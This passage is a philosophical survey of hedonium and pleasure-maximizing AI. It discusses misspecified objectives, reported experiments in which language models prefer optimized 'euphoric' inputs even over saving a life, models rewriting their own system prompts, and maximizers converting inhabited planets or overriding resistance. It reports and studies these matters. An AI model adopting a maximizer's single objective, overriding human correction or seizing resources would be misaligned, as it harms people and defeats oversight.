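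Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that certain changes to the model prevent the loss. If the robot has to keep the omitted attributes constant, and its objective matches the person's utility in every other respect, any gain in the objective also raises the person's utility. This restriction would also stop a robot from turning inhabited planets into hedonium, whichever theory of value is true. But the set of things to keep constant is large and mostly unknown.

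Another remedy lets the person revise the objective at regular intervals. If the robot wastes nothing and does not move too fast, the person can keep directing it towards whichever attributes currently matter most, and utility improves up to a point. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state. But revision helps only if the person notices what is disappearing and wants to keep it. Someone who had sincerely concluded that only pleasure matters would not revise the objective even if they saw novelty disappearing.

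### Whether learned values would be fragile

In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, the researcher Katja Grace doubts that an AI's values would have such a large gap. The usual illustrations involve a person who writes down human values by hand and forgets one. Grace expects a system that learned from many scenarios what human flourishing looks like to come much closer, just as a modern machine learning system produces far better faces than a person who writes a description of a face and generates examples from it. She likens forgetting to write down that consciousness is good to forgetting to mention that faces have nostrils, and she expects learned models to avoid such errors most of the time.

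Grace suggests that even a handwritten description of human values might be quite close if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it. She agrees that neither method would capture those values exactly, but she is not convinced that every remaining error would be ruinous. If no AI suddenly takes over the world, people can keep correcting these systems, and the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than the systems gain influence. The result could be a wonderful future, though not the best possible one.

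The comparison with faces is imperfect because a system that generates faces produces typical ones, while an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest. A model that judges ordinary faces well may give its top score to an image that no person would recognize as a face. A learned model of flourishing could likewise judge familiar lives accurately but give its top score to some strange arrangement of matter. Experiments that optimize inputs for a language model's measured wellbeing involve a small version of this problem. So Grace's reply is more convincing for systems that stay close to their examples, or that people can correct, than for the unrestrained optimizer in the argument for hedonium.

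Grace's reply is not a defense of the reduction either. An AI that learned its values from people would learn that they dislike endless repetition and want their friends to be real. If hedonism is true, the AI would have learned a mistake, and the varied future it made would be worse than hedonium. Better learning also would not stop a convinced hedonist from deliberately telling an AI to maximize pleasure.

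### The hedonist's reply

To a hedonist, the argument from boredom assumes its conclusion. Replaying the best experience is a loss only if novelty has value of its own, which hedonists deny. The theorem cannot settle the matter, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a list of attributes that someone has already chosen and assume that utility rises with each of them. The hedonist's list has one item, the balance of pleasure over displeasure, so an objective that includes it omits nothing. Knowledge and friendship may still fall to their minimum, but on this view nothing of value is lost with them.

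A hedonist can also reply that, as with the oyster, readers who find the replayed future dull may be imagining a boredom that the mind itself never feels. For a hedonist, boredom is bad because it is unpleasant, so a mind that never feels it is better off.

Yudkowsky judges the future by human values, which he thinks exist only in human brains, and he describes human boredom as one particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce. He does not claim that this mind would be dissatisfied, or that novelty is valuable from every point of view. This is a fair way to argue against someone who claims that people ultimately value only pleasure. His case would be cleaner if it compared a future of varied experiences with a future of one repeated experience, with the same amount of pleasure in each. Anyone who still prefers the varied future after thinking hard about it values something besides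 pleasure.

Hedonists who are making a claim about what is worth wanting can accept this and use Yudkowsky's account of boredom as a debunking argument. If people dislike repetition only because they happened to evolve that way, their dislike is poor evidence that a repetitive universe is worse.

Yudkowsky answers that people give up an old value only because of a higher one, which is also a product of human brains. The hedonist then has to name the value that overrides the love of novelty. Evolution produced the love of pleasure, the obvious candidate, just as it produced the love of novelty.

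## Language models given inputs optimized for wellbeing

For the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues searched for inputs that make language models appear happiest. They created text and images that models choose over almost any other option offered. Because the search optimized a single measure, it gives some idea, on a small scale, of what happens when a system optimizes only one thing that is supposed to resemble pleasure.

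### Measuring functional wellbeing

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, defines functional wellbeing as behaviour that would indicate positive or negative welfare in a being with clear moral status. A model could show this behaviour without feeling anything, and the researchers take no position on whether models are conscious.

The researchers' main measure is based on the models' choices. As the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) describes in *Do bots feel bad?*, the researchers showed a model transcripts of two conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which one had made it happier or less sad. They collected such choices from 56 models, using images and audio clips as well as conversations.

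They then fitted numbers to the choices. Each experience gets a mean μ, which is higher the more the model tends to choose it, and a standard deviation σ, which reflects how much the model's valuation varies. In the standard version of this method, the predicted probability of choosing A over B is

Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A has a mean of 2, B has a mean of 1 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

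These numbers record how reliably a model picks one thing over another, not amounts of pleasure. Someone who always takes two biscuits over one could give the pair a much higher score, even if the second biscuit adds hardly any pleasure. The total view adds up amounts of welfare, which these numbers do not supply.

The researchers also estimated a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, formatting data scored +0.50, coding and debugging +0.70, and positive personal reflection, such as a user sharing good news, +2.30.

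As a check, they asked models to rate how happy an experience had made them on a scale from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the scores from choices, according to Williams. With a correlation of that size, one measure accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. The two measures agreed more closely in larger models.

### Euphorics

Ren and colleagues call the inputs they optimized to raise wellbeing "euphorics". They made readable text, images, and soft prompts, which are strings of numbers fed to a model in place of words. For the text, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding passages that a model preferred in hypothetical comparisons.

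*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walkthrough of the paper, explains how the images were made. The search starts from random noise. Each step calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's preference score for the image, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise that score. For Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a model that accepts both images and text, the score started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and levelled off near +4.5. The finished image still looks like television static to a person.

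The researchers optimized only for which of two options a model preferred, as Ren explained to Gioino (2026) in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, an article in *Fortune*. The walkthrough reports that self-rated happiness also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and that a sentiment score for the models' open-ended writing rose by 0.48. The share of test conversations that did not count as clearly negative rose from 79.3% to 96.3%. The models did about as well as before on five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, conversation, following instructions and coding, so the images had not simply confused them.

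Some of the preferences were extreme. Researchers had models rank 30 images together with 644 descriptions of events, and the euphoric images ranked above 97% to 100% of the descriptions, including the end of world hunger and a cure for cancer. In what the Center for AI Safety calls contrived settings, models also chose a euphoric string over saving a human life. How alarming this is depends on how the models interpreted the question. A person might honestly say that an afternoon with friends would make them happier than learning that a stranger had survived, without thinking that the afternoon was more important.

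Another experiment tested whether models would seek the images out. A model chose between four unlabelled options, each showing it an image from a different pool, and one pool contained euphorics. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models chose that pool 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*.

This resembles only slightly the endless replay chosen by Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, because the pool held several images and 100 rounds is a short time for boredom to develop. The models also chose something else in 18% to 39% of the rounds, which could be exploration or noise as easily as a taste for variety.

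### A cosy scene and a screen of static

The Center for AI Safety has published a text euphoric made for Qwen 2.5 72B. It describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread, soft grass, a cup of tea, laughing friends and a loved one's hand, and ends with the word "enough". Someone who thinks human values are many and separate could find this encouraging, since a search for maximum happiness produced a text that includes friendship and gratitude.

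However, the search was for readable text, and the model that judged it had learned from human writing, where happy scenes look much like this one. The string also only describes a friend and bread. If reading it did make a model happy, the model would be more like Yudkowsky's mind that wrongly feels it has found the perfect lover than like a person with friends.

The images seem to support the opposite conclusion, because people can see nothing in them to value. They also support the worry about Katja Grace's comparison with generated faces, since the models gave their top scores to something no person would recognize. The models, however, reported seeing kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces, a woman holding a laughing baby, and a garden with deer and butterflies.

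The static probably has more to do with the method than with happiness. Researchers have long used the same technique of combining many tiny pixel changes to make image classifiers mislabel pictures. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* also reports that a euphoric image made for one model has little or no effect on another, which suggests that the image exploits quirks of the model it was made for.

The same kind of objective produced a description of a cosy scene when the search could change words, and an image of static when it could change pixels. Both searches varied the input without changing the model. Someone making hedonium would also design the mind, and we can't infer much from either result about what that mind would be like.

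### Models that rewrite themselves to be happier

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let models search for their own inputs. He gave six models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, tools for rewriting their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations and wrote an evaluation. It could then adopt the draft and begin another round, or declare that it had converged, meaning that further changes would not help. Runs normally had a limit of 20 rounds.

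In Happiness Mode, the model received instructions to create a happier version of itself. The instructions specified that the user's happiness was not the goal and left the model to decide what happiness meant. Of the other two modes, one had no assigned goal and the other had the goal of becoming "better". Each model ran three times in each mode, for a total of 54 runs, 18 of them in Happiness Mode.

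Whether a run ended early depended more on the model than on the mode. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared convergence in every run, including all six of their happiness runs. Opus usually did so within one to three rounds, saying that more changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". OpenAI's GPT-4o declared convergence in only one of its nine runs, so at least two of its three happiness runs ended without such a declaration. xAI's Grok-4 converged in Happiness Mode but not when its task was to improve. Google's Gemini-3 Pro wrote elaborate personas that swung back and forth without settling.

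Convergence here means that a model decided to stop, not that the models reached the same result. Their prompts shared some stated values across all three modes, such as honesty, clarity and curiosity, but Stroganov cautions that this finding concerns the text of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The models also judged their own success, so a model's claim to have become happier is only as reliable as its self-assessment.

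The Claude models stopped when they judged that they had done enough, which Muehlhauser and Helm's paperclip-making superoptimizer never does. Telling a model to become happier therefore does not turn it into a maximizer. GPT-4o kept going, but this is weak evidence of maximizing, because a model can keep adding to its instructions without getting closer to its goal.

### Whether the scores measure pleasure

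Williams accepts that *AI Wellbeing* and two similar studies have found internal states that affect what models do. He doubts that these states play the role of valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. Even someone who sets consciousness aside has to say what that role is. Williams argues that important parts of it remain untested in language models, and that the existing experiments do not separate valence from several things that resemble it.

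A model asked which conversation made it happier could give consistent answers without being in a pleasant state. It could judge which conversation went better (a value judgment), pick the one it would sooner have again (a preference), estimate which one a person would have enjoyed more, or answer as a friendly assistant would (role-play). The researchers also say they want to capture an experience as it is lived, but they ask about it afterwards, and people's verdicts on past experiences can differ from how those experiences felt.

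The best reply is that euphorics shifted several measures even though the search optimized only one. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that the measures reflect something shared. They could also predict a model's choices from its internal activity with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% from numbers fitted to the choices themselves. They conclude that the scores are not merely a product of the text a model writes.

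Both results suggest that the scores reflect something inside the model, but it could be a judgment that a scene is pleasant rather than wellbeing. Anthropic researchers whose work Williams discusses found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the same internal representations for the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in stories. If other models work this way, a picture that a model interprets as a woman with a laughing baby might activate its representation of happiness because the people in the picture are happy. That could produce cheerful writing and high ratings.

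Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, are more optimistic about measurement. They propose checking whether several measures agree and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. For models fine-tuned to shift their welfare, they also propose a comparison with the original model on the same conversation history. The measures agree fairly well for euphorics, and the experiment with four options gives some evidence of an effect on behaviour. But these are tests for functional welfare, and a model could pass them without feeling anything. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises the remaining problem of how to rule out that a model has no pleasant or unpleasant states and has learned from its training data to respond as if it did.

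Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that the apparent feelings might belong to a character the system is playing. In that case, what is good for the character might differ from what, if anything, is good for the system.

### Whether the highest score is worth having

A one-line program that prints "7" when asked how happy it is would score higher than the models' average self-rating, with or without euphorics, but hedonists would not want a universe full of copies of that program.

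The study's ranking of models by wellbeing raises a subtler version of this problem. The ranking uses 500 realistic conversations, and Gioino reports that in every family tested, the smaller model scored higher than the larger one. Anyone who wanted only to maximize the score would replace large models with small ones. Ren suggests that larger models may register rudeness more acutely and find tedious tasks more boring. If so, smaller models score higher partly because they notice less. Many people would hesitate to call that a better life, but a hedonist could say that a mind untroubled by rudeness is better off.

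Suppose the critics are wrong and the scores rise exactly when a model feels more pleasure. A hedonist would then have a reason to show models euphoric images continually. Whether that would be better than saving a life would depend on how much pleasure each produced. A choice between A and B does not measure that. People who deny that pleasure is the only value could accept every result and still object that the friends described in the text euphoric do not exist. The Center for AI Safety warns that blindly maximizing the preferences of AIs is unlikely to lead to outcomes humans find desirable. Hedonists can agree, since they deny that human desires determine which outcome is best.

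## What a pleasure maximizer would build

What a pleasure maximizer would build depends on the resources needed to produce pleasure at different intensities. *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, an essay by an advocate, recommends sending out self-copying probes to turn as much of the universe's unthinking matter as possible into a state with the maximum pleasure per unit of mass. That state may not be the overwhelming ecstasy people usually picture, because the most intense experiences may not yield the most pleasure per unit of mass, just as the fastest car is rarely the one that goes furthest on a litre of fuel.

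### Pleasure and pain per joule

Carl Shulman's 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium is about whether pleasure costs as much energy as pain. He wrote it for people who judge the future by its total pleasure minus its total pain, and who want to know, for example, how much would be lost if an asteroid wiped out humanity. Since hedonium and dolorium would swamp every other source of feeling, he says, such a person can estimate the net pleasure from colonizing the galaxy as

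(hedonium × H) − (dolorium × D),

where H is the number of units of pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and D is the number of units of pain that dolorium yields per joule.

By default, Shulman expects H and D to be equal. An experience may have to be open to reflection, or connected to memory and decision-making, to count as pleasure or pain, but that requirement would apply equally to both. He sets aside the apparent greater strength of the worst human pains compared with the best pleasures. An animal loses far more reproductive success by dying than it gains from a single sex act, so natural selection would have favored making a deadly injury hurt more than an orgasm pleases. Someone making hedonium wouldn't be trying to guide an animal's behavior and could set pleasure to its maximum.

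If H equals D, the future is good on balance as long as it contains more hedonium than dolorium, and Shulman thinks even quite weak benevolence could bring that about. But this depends heavily on H and D being equal. If a civilization devotes three joules to hedonium for every two to dolorium, and each joule yields one unit of pleasure or suffering, the net balance is one unit of pleasure, but it becomes one unit of suffering if dolorium yields two units per joule.

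The commenter Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states of mind may also be easier to produce than pleasant ones. Someone replied in the same thread that evolution attached pain to bodily damage, which is disordered and easy to detect, and that artificial minds need not share this link. That removes one reason to think pain is easier to produce, but it isn't evidence that pleasure is equally easy. Magnus Vinding raises a separate doubt in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*. On some Epicurean views, the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, so hedonium would be merely content, however much energy went into it.

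Knutsson (2017) points out that Shulman's comparison leaves out the cost of creating the hardware and software, which might be lower for pain. He also notes that a hedonistic utilitarian wants the greatest sum of pleasure rather than the greatest intensity. He says it is an open question whether a machine would reach a higher sum by combining units of pleasure into one intense experience or by spreading them over many weaker ones.

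### Why mediocre experiences might win

In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) considers robots that copy themselves, travel from planet to planet and try to maximize total welfare. He argues that they should spread their resources over many experiences if each further improvement to an experience takes more resources than the last.

When the robots start work on a planet, the first improvements take few resources. Later ones take more, and eventually the resources needed for the next improvement would produce more pleasure on a new planet. Robots built to maximize total pleasure leave at that point, although they could still make the planet much better. Because they do this everywhere, experiences throughout the universe are mediocre.

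The numbers in this illustration are not Trammell's. Suppose an experience of welfare w requires 4 + w² units of resource. Having a mind at all takes 4 units, and making its experience that good takes another w². The robots have 104 units.

| Welfare of each experience | Cost of each | Number of experiences | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20, with 4 units left over | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 13 | 26 |
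| 3 | 13 | 8 | 24 |
| 10 | 104 | 1 | 10 |

Thirteen experiences at level 2 produce 2.6 times as much welfare as one at level 10, so the level-2 experiences are the hedonium in this example.

To find the best level for any fixed cost F, divide the cost by the welfare it buys. Each unit of welfare costs

(F + w²) ÷ w = F/w + w.

The first term falls as w rises, because a better experience spreads the fixed cost over more welfare, while the second term rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at w = √F, so a fixed cost of 4 gives a best level of 2.

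So the fewer resources it takes to make a mind, the less happy each mind should be. If F drops from 4 to 0.01, the best level drops from 2 to 0.1. The same 104 units then produce 5,200 barely good experiences with a total welfare of 520, twenty times the previous total. This is an engineering route to the Repugnant Conclusion, the total view's verdict that enough lives barely worth living are better than fewer excellent ones. Trammell's "potatium" is probably a joke about "muzak and potatoes", a stock description of such lives. *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't* objects to that description and suggests that a life with no pain and a few simple pleasures, such as basking in the sun, would be tranquil rather than drab.

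The earlier contrast between hedonium and the oyster was based on the assumption that hedonium's pleasure would be as strong as possible. If creating minds takes few resources and making their pleasure intense takes many, a maximizer would build something much closer to McTaggart's oyster. People who reject the oyster's life because its pleasure is so faint would then object to hedonium for the same reason.

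### When expansion slows down

Robots that leave a planet half-improved need somewhere else to go. According to Trammell, expanding through space has diminishing returns over a finite time horizon, so the robots would generally bring each place closer to its best possible state.

One reason for the diminishing returns is geometric. Probes that leave in every direction at a constant speed fill a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of their travel time, so its yearly growth falls from about 33% in the eleventh year to about 0.3% in the thousand-and-first. A deadline makes late expansion even less worthwhile, because a planet that the robots reach just before the end has hardly any time left to contain pleasure. Robots on the older planets then do better to improve what they already have.

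Reachable space is limited too. In *Spreading happiness to stars seems ...* (2012), Shulman explains that the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us, so probes could only reach those within a few billion light-years. He imagines two civilizations racing to settle them. The Locusts care only about expanding, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives. He argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts and wait to produce welfare until there is little left to claim. The instructions for this might add one part in a billion to the data a probe carries and slow it by one part in a trillion, which would put the Eudaimonians 0.01 light-years behind after 10 billion light-years.

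This is a good reply to the worry that competition in space would leave room for only small quantities of hedonium. It applies equally to a civilization whose probes are programmed to make intense bliss, mild contentment or anything else, so competition does not determine which of them fills the galaxies. Commenters added conditions, including that settlers can defend what they claim and that the probes' goals do not mutate. Shulman thinks error-correcting codes would make substantive mutation many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

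The formula shows how a shortage of places can raise the level of welfare. Suppose now that the 4 units are used to reach and prepare a planet, and each planet holds one experience. The robots still have 104 units.

| Planets within reach | Spent on each planet used | Welfare on each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 52 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 13 | 3 | 24 |
| 13 or more | 8 | 2 | 26 |

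With thirteen or more planets, the robots settle thirteen and stop improving at level 2. With only one, they spend everything on it and reach level 10.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of one experience per planet. If the robots can put any number of minds on a planet, and each mind takes 4 + w² units, then 104 units on a single planet still produce thirteen experiences at level 2. Running out of planets raises the level only if the robots can't use the leftover resources to make more minds where they are. A maximizer that works with computer hardware could probably use them this way, since it can run many small programs on one machine as easily as one large one. The finite horizon may therefore do less to restore the case for intense bliss than it first appears.

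### If costs do not rise

Suppose instead that each further unit of welfare requires the same amount of resources as the last, or less. The next table shows the total welfare that 104 units of resources produce under three formulas for the amount required, when the robots divide the resources equally among one, two or thirteen experiences.

| Cost of an experience | One experience | Two | Thirteen |
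|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + w² (rising unit cost) | 10 | 13.9 | 26 |
| 4 + 10w (constant unit cost) | 10 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| 4 + 10√w (falling unit cost) | 100 | 46.1 | 2.1 |

When each additional unit of pleasure takes the same amount of resources, dividing the resources among several experiences only repeats the fixed overhead. When each additional unit takes less than the last, the maximizer has an overwhelming reason to put everything into a single experience. In practice, some physical limit on the size of a mind would probably leave a few enormous experiences instead of one. *Why I hope certain hedonic utilitarians don't control the ...* argues that maximizing pleasure will probably not maximize the number of happy lives. The difference is most extreme when additional pleasure takes fewer and fewer resources, because one vast mind could then contain nearly all the pleasure in the universe while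 nobody else existed.

Nobody knows which formula is closest to the truth. The resources needed per unit of pleasure would tend to rise if there are many ways to improve an experience and the maximizer uses the most efficient first. They might fall if the parts of a mind that make pleasure possible, such as memory or attention, can support much more pleasure once they exist. If intensity were just a number in a program, raising it would take almost no resources, but a hedonist would then have to explain why the larger number was more pleasure. The program that prints "7" when asked how happy it is raises the same problem.

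The choice of formula also depends on how one measures pleasure. Knutsson doubts that anyone has explained what a unit of pleasure is. He compares asking whether pleasure or pain is more energy-efficient to asking whether a joule produces more "fearons" of fear or "pridons" of pride. One academic proposal defines the unit as the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice. Knutsson replies that building a machine to have as many noticeable differences as possible might seem like cheating, since the machine might not seem to us to feel more than a person does.

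His doubt directly affects the case of the thirteen mediocre experiences. Suppose a critic says that the right measure of welfare is the square of w. The experience at level 10 now counts for 100, and the thirteen at level 2 count for 4 each, or 52 in total. The minds and the resources they use are the same, but the single intense experience now counts for more. Ranking experiences from worse to better cannot settle which measure is right, because both measures put them in the same order, so choosing between them requires an account of what makes one pleasure twice as great as another.

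However many resources experiences require, the result is uniform. If an experience at level w takes 4 + w² units of resources, one level is best, and experiences at any other level waste resources. Trammell does expect a mix of mediocre experiences, which could arise if conditions differ from place to place. Experiences should be at level 3 in a region where the fixed part of the formula is 9, and at level 2 in a neighbouring region where it is 4. But the maximizer gains nothing from the difference itself. Forethought's *The Saturation View* describes this pattern more generally, noting that many theories favour spending a fixed pot of resources on replicas of a small number of beings. An objection to hedonium based on its sameness therefore holds in every version of the calculation, but an argument for it based on how ecstatic it would be doesn't hold in all of them.

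### Gradients of bliss

David Pearce contrasts utilitronium with a future that also contains far more pleasure than the present but keeps people in it, which he calls life animated by gradients of intelligent bliss. Minds would still feel better or worse depending on what happened to them, but their whole range of feeling would be much higher, and even their low points could be richer than the best moments of human life today. Someone whose range moved up this way would seem to keep most of their memories, values and preferences.

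This is why Pearce thinks gradients attract people who fear losing themselves in utilitronium. He is not sure that anyone's self would survive the change, or that it would matter ethically if it did. He also finds the fear hard to reconcile with the fact that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long, or that they lost their sense of self during it. He asks whether anyone would want a far more intense pleasure to stop if it could go on indefinitely, and whether they should.

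The comparison with orgasm helps the hedonist less than Pearce suggests. Someone absorbed in a pleasure may not want it to stop, but that is different from deciding beforehand that nothing else should ever happen. People who enjoy orgasms still make plans for other things. A hedonist can answer that those plans are worth having only for the pleasure they bring, but that is the claim in dispute. It is also unclear whether undifferentiated bliss would leave a subject who could want anything.

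Pearce also has a practical reason for preferring gradients. Intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news, and a mind that feels equally wonderful whatever happens has nothing to respond to. He doubts, for example, that intracranial self-stimulation, in which an animal or person triggers the brain's reward system directly, is compatible with critical insight, because it is uniformly rewarding. He also expects selection against minds disposed to permanent orgasm, whereas minds with gradients could last indefinitely and look after the universe.

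### Whether a maximizer could choose gradients

A pleasure maximizer could support gradients of bliss for now, because nobody knows how to make utilitronium and finding out will take intelligent minds that respond to their surroundings. This fits Pearce's advice that classical utilitarians should work for gradients first. The gradients would be a means, so a maximizer would drop them once something else worked better. If machines without feelings could run the probes and maintain the hardware, it would not need happy caretakers.

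Once the technology is available, the dips reduce the total pleasure. A mind whose welfare moves between 8 and 10 averages 9, a tenth less than a mind that stays at 10. Variation also takes more resources, because each increase in welfare needs more than the last. Suppose a mind at welfare level w needs 4 + w² units at each moment, and compare a mind that is always at level 2 with one that spends half its time at level 1 and half at level 3. Both average 2. The steady mind needs 8 units, but the varying one needs 4 plus the average of 1 and 9, which is 9 units. The extra unit equals the variance of its welfare. With 104 units available, varying minds produce a total welfare of about 23, while steady minds produce 26.

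A maximizer would keep some variation if pleasure required it. Perhaps no mind can go on enjoying a state that never changes, just as people stop noticing a constant smell. The maximizer would then look for the cycle of rises and dips with the highest average pleasure for the resources it uses, and copy it everywhere. The result would have gradients of pleasure without the varied lives and continuing plans that make Pearce's future attractive.

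Pearce also describes a compromise, in which utilitronium fills the universe except for an island of minds living on gradients of bliss. He expects most objectors not to care what happens to inert matter outside their own world, just as most people today would not mind if someone turned a rock on the far side of the moon into utilitronium. But the island's matter could also be producing more pleasure, so a strict maximizer would leave it alone only if taking it would lose more pleasure than it gained, for example because the inhabitants could resist.

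Pearce favours gradients for reasons other than maximizing pleasure. William Joy begins his interview with Pearce, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), by describing him as a lexical negative utilitarian, someone who puts reducing suffering ahead of any amount of pleasure. If neither a future of gradients nor one of utilitronium contains suffering, he has no reason under that priority to prefer utilitronium, and he can choose gradients because people want them. A classical utilitarian can't make that choice while any matter remains to be converted. Pearce concludes that classical utilitarianism may be a greater threat to intelligent life than negative utilitarianism, because a negative utilitarian's duties end when suffering does.

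Suffering has not ended yet, and utilitronium would end it as surely as gradients of bliss would. In the Blog of the APA's *What It's Like to Be a Philosopher* (2023), Pearce says he would not hesitate to start a utilitronium shockwave if he got the chance.

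## Whether identical blissful states count, and for whom

A maximizer could find the most efficient source of pleasure and still fail by its own standard, because the thing it copied might not feel anything, or the copies after the first might add nothing to the total. Even if every copy feels bliss and counts, it isn't obvious that the pleasure is good for anyone.

### Whether a sealed mind can be happy

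In *Hedonium's semantic problem* (2015), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that the simplest kinds of hedonium would contain no happiness. His example is a program that keeps a number called "My_happiness" at its maximum and endlessly repeats that it has ultimate happiness. If these labels made the program happy, then swapping the meanings of the English words "happiness" and "suffering" would turn a universe of such programs from bliss to agony, even though the programs would run exactly as before. A change in English can't do that, so the program contains only a label for happiness.

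Armstrong takes the underlying idea from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that following rules for shuffling symbols does not amount to understanding them. Searle thought living brains were special, but Armstrong thinks a simulated Napoleon could understand a virtual battle as well as the real Napoleon understood a real one, because his thoughts correspond to things around him and he can find out whether his predictions were right. In Armstrong's view, a process that mimicked Napoleon's thoughts by chance, with no battle around it, would understand nothing.

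By this standard, hedonium has to be larger than people tend to imagine. If the blissful state includes a happy memory, the program must store, retrieve and use memories every time it runs. It can't save resources by pointing to a memory module that never runs, because someone could replace the module's contents without affecting the part that runs. Expectation is even harder to include, because a mind that expects things is sometimes right and sometimes surprised, while a mind that replays one moment is either right every time or wrong every time. A mind that enjoys being free to explore does not have that freedom if other copies fill all the space around it.

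Armstrong's argument leads to a future with a vast number of complex agents that choose, interact and explore, and are as happy as possible. He would probably not object to that future, but he doubts that "hedonium" is the right name for it.

The example of the swapped words shows that a program isn't happy just because something in it is labeled happiness, but it leaves open whether a feeling has to refer to anything. A mouse has no word for pain, and no change in English could turn its pain into pleasure. A commenter on the essay objected that understanding the world and feeling something may have different requirements. The commenter added that if an animal's mind can be as happy as a person's, Armstrong's argument limits how densely a maximizer could pack pleasure but does not rule out hedonium. Armstrong granted in the discussion that a perfect virtual reality can give symbols their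 meaning as well as the real world can, so a maximizer could meet part of his standard by giving each mind a small virtual world.

Armstrong applies the same standard to suffering. An AI might simulate people to predict them, and the simulated people might suffer. He thinks the AI can avoid this if its predictions are as simple as a line of text describing someone in agony. That is plausible for a line of text, but much less so for a small looped program that seemed to be in pain. Anyone who would switch that program off to be safe has some reason to take a blissful version of it seriously.

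### Feelings and attitudes

How serious Armstrong's problem is depends on what pleasure is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Pleasure*, some people have found it obvious from introspection that pleasure is a simple feeling. Bramble (2013) defends a felt-quality theory of this kind in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*. The usual objection is that pleasant experiences, such as soaking in a hot tub, finishing a crossword and winning an award, don't seem to share a sensation. Feldman denies in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert* that there is any such feeling as "pleasure itself". Shelly Kagan suggests that pleasantness is more like volume, which every sound has to some degree but which is not itself a sound.

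Attitude theories avoid this objection, because people can want sensations that have nothing else in common. Heathwood's theory is one example. In Richard Brandt's, a sensation is pleasant when the subject wants it to continue. Timothy Schroeder holds that pleasure represents an increase in how well one's desires are satisfied. Feldman (2004), in *Pleasure and the good life*, bases his hedonism on the attitude of being pleased about something, as when someone is pleased that a shop is open.

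| Theory | What pleasure is | What hedonium would need |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive feeling | A particular feeling | That feeling, perhaps with nothing else |
| Kagan's volume analogy | A dimension along which experiences vary | Some experience to be pleasant |
| Heathwood's desire theory | A sensation its subject wants to be having | A sensation and a mind that can want it |
| Schroeder's theory | A representation of rising desire satisfaction | Desires, and a way to represent how well they are satisfied |
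| Feldman's attitudinal theory | Being pleased about something | A mind that can think about something |

All five theories allow some kind of hedonium, but the distinctive feeling theory allows the simplest. A bare feeling doesn't refer to anything, so it doesn't need a world outside it. On Heathwood's theory, the mind has to want its own sensation, but it can have that sensation in complete isolation. Armstrong's problem is most serious for Schroeder's theory and Feldman's, because a mind needs meaningful thoughts to represent how things are or to be pleased about them.

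Attitude theories also make it harder to simplify a mind without losing its pleasure. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini describe a common account of desire in an earlier paper, also called *AI Wellbeing*. On this account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A mind that wants its bliss must therefore be able to defend it. Nothing in hedonium ever threatens the bliss, so the machinery for defending it is never used, and a maximizer short of matter would want to remove that machinery. But removing it would also remove the desire and, on Heathwood's theory, the pleasure.

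Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask which theories would let existing software feel pleasure. They consider language agents, which are programs that give a language model a memory, goals and the ability to plan. They think these agents probably have no pleasure if pleasure is a feeling, but if it is an attitude, the agents may already have some or might need only small design changes. So the feeling theory, which allows the simplest hedonium, gives the least reason to think that anyone is close to making it.

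Philosophers have not settled which kind of theory of pleasure is right. In *Unknown pleasures*, Bramble (2020) argues that neither Heathwood nor Feldman has explained how an attitude theory can allow for unnoticed pleasures. If Bramble is right, a mind too simple to notice its own bliss could still enjoy it.

### Whether exact copies add up

Suppose a minimal mind feels pleasure worth 10 units of welfare, and a maximizer makes a million exact copies of it. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or share one, which he calls Unification. The million copies have ten million units of welfare between them if Duplication is true, but only ten if Unification is true, because they all share a single experience.

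Bostrom argues for Duplication, beginning with pain. If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in agony adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason to object. Torturing a person would likewise add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. Bostrom finds this far-fetched.

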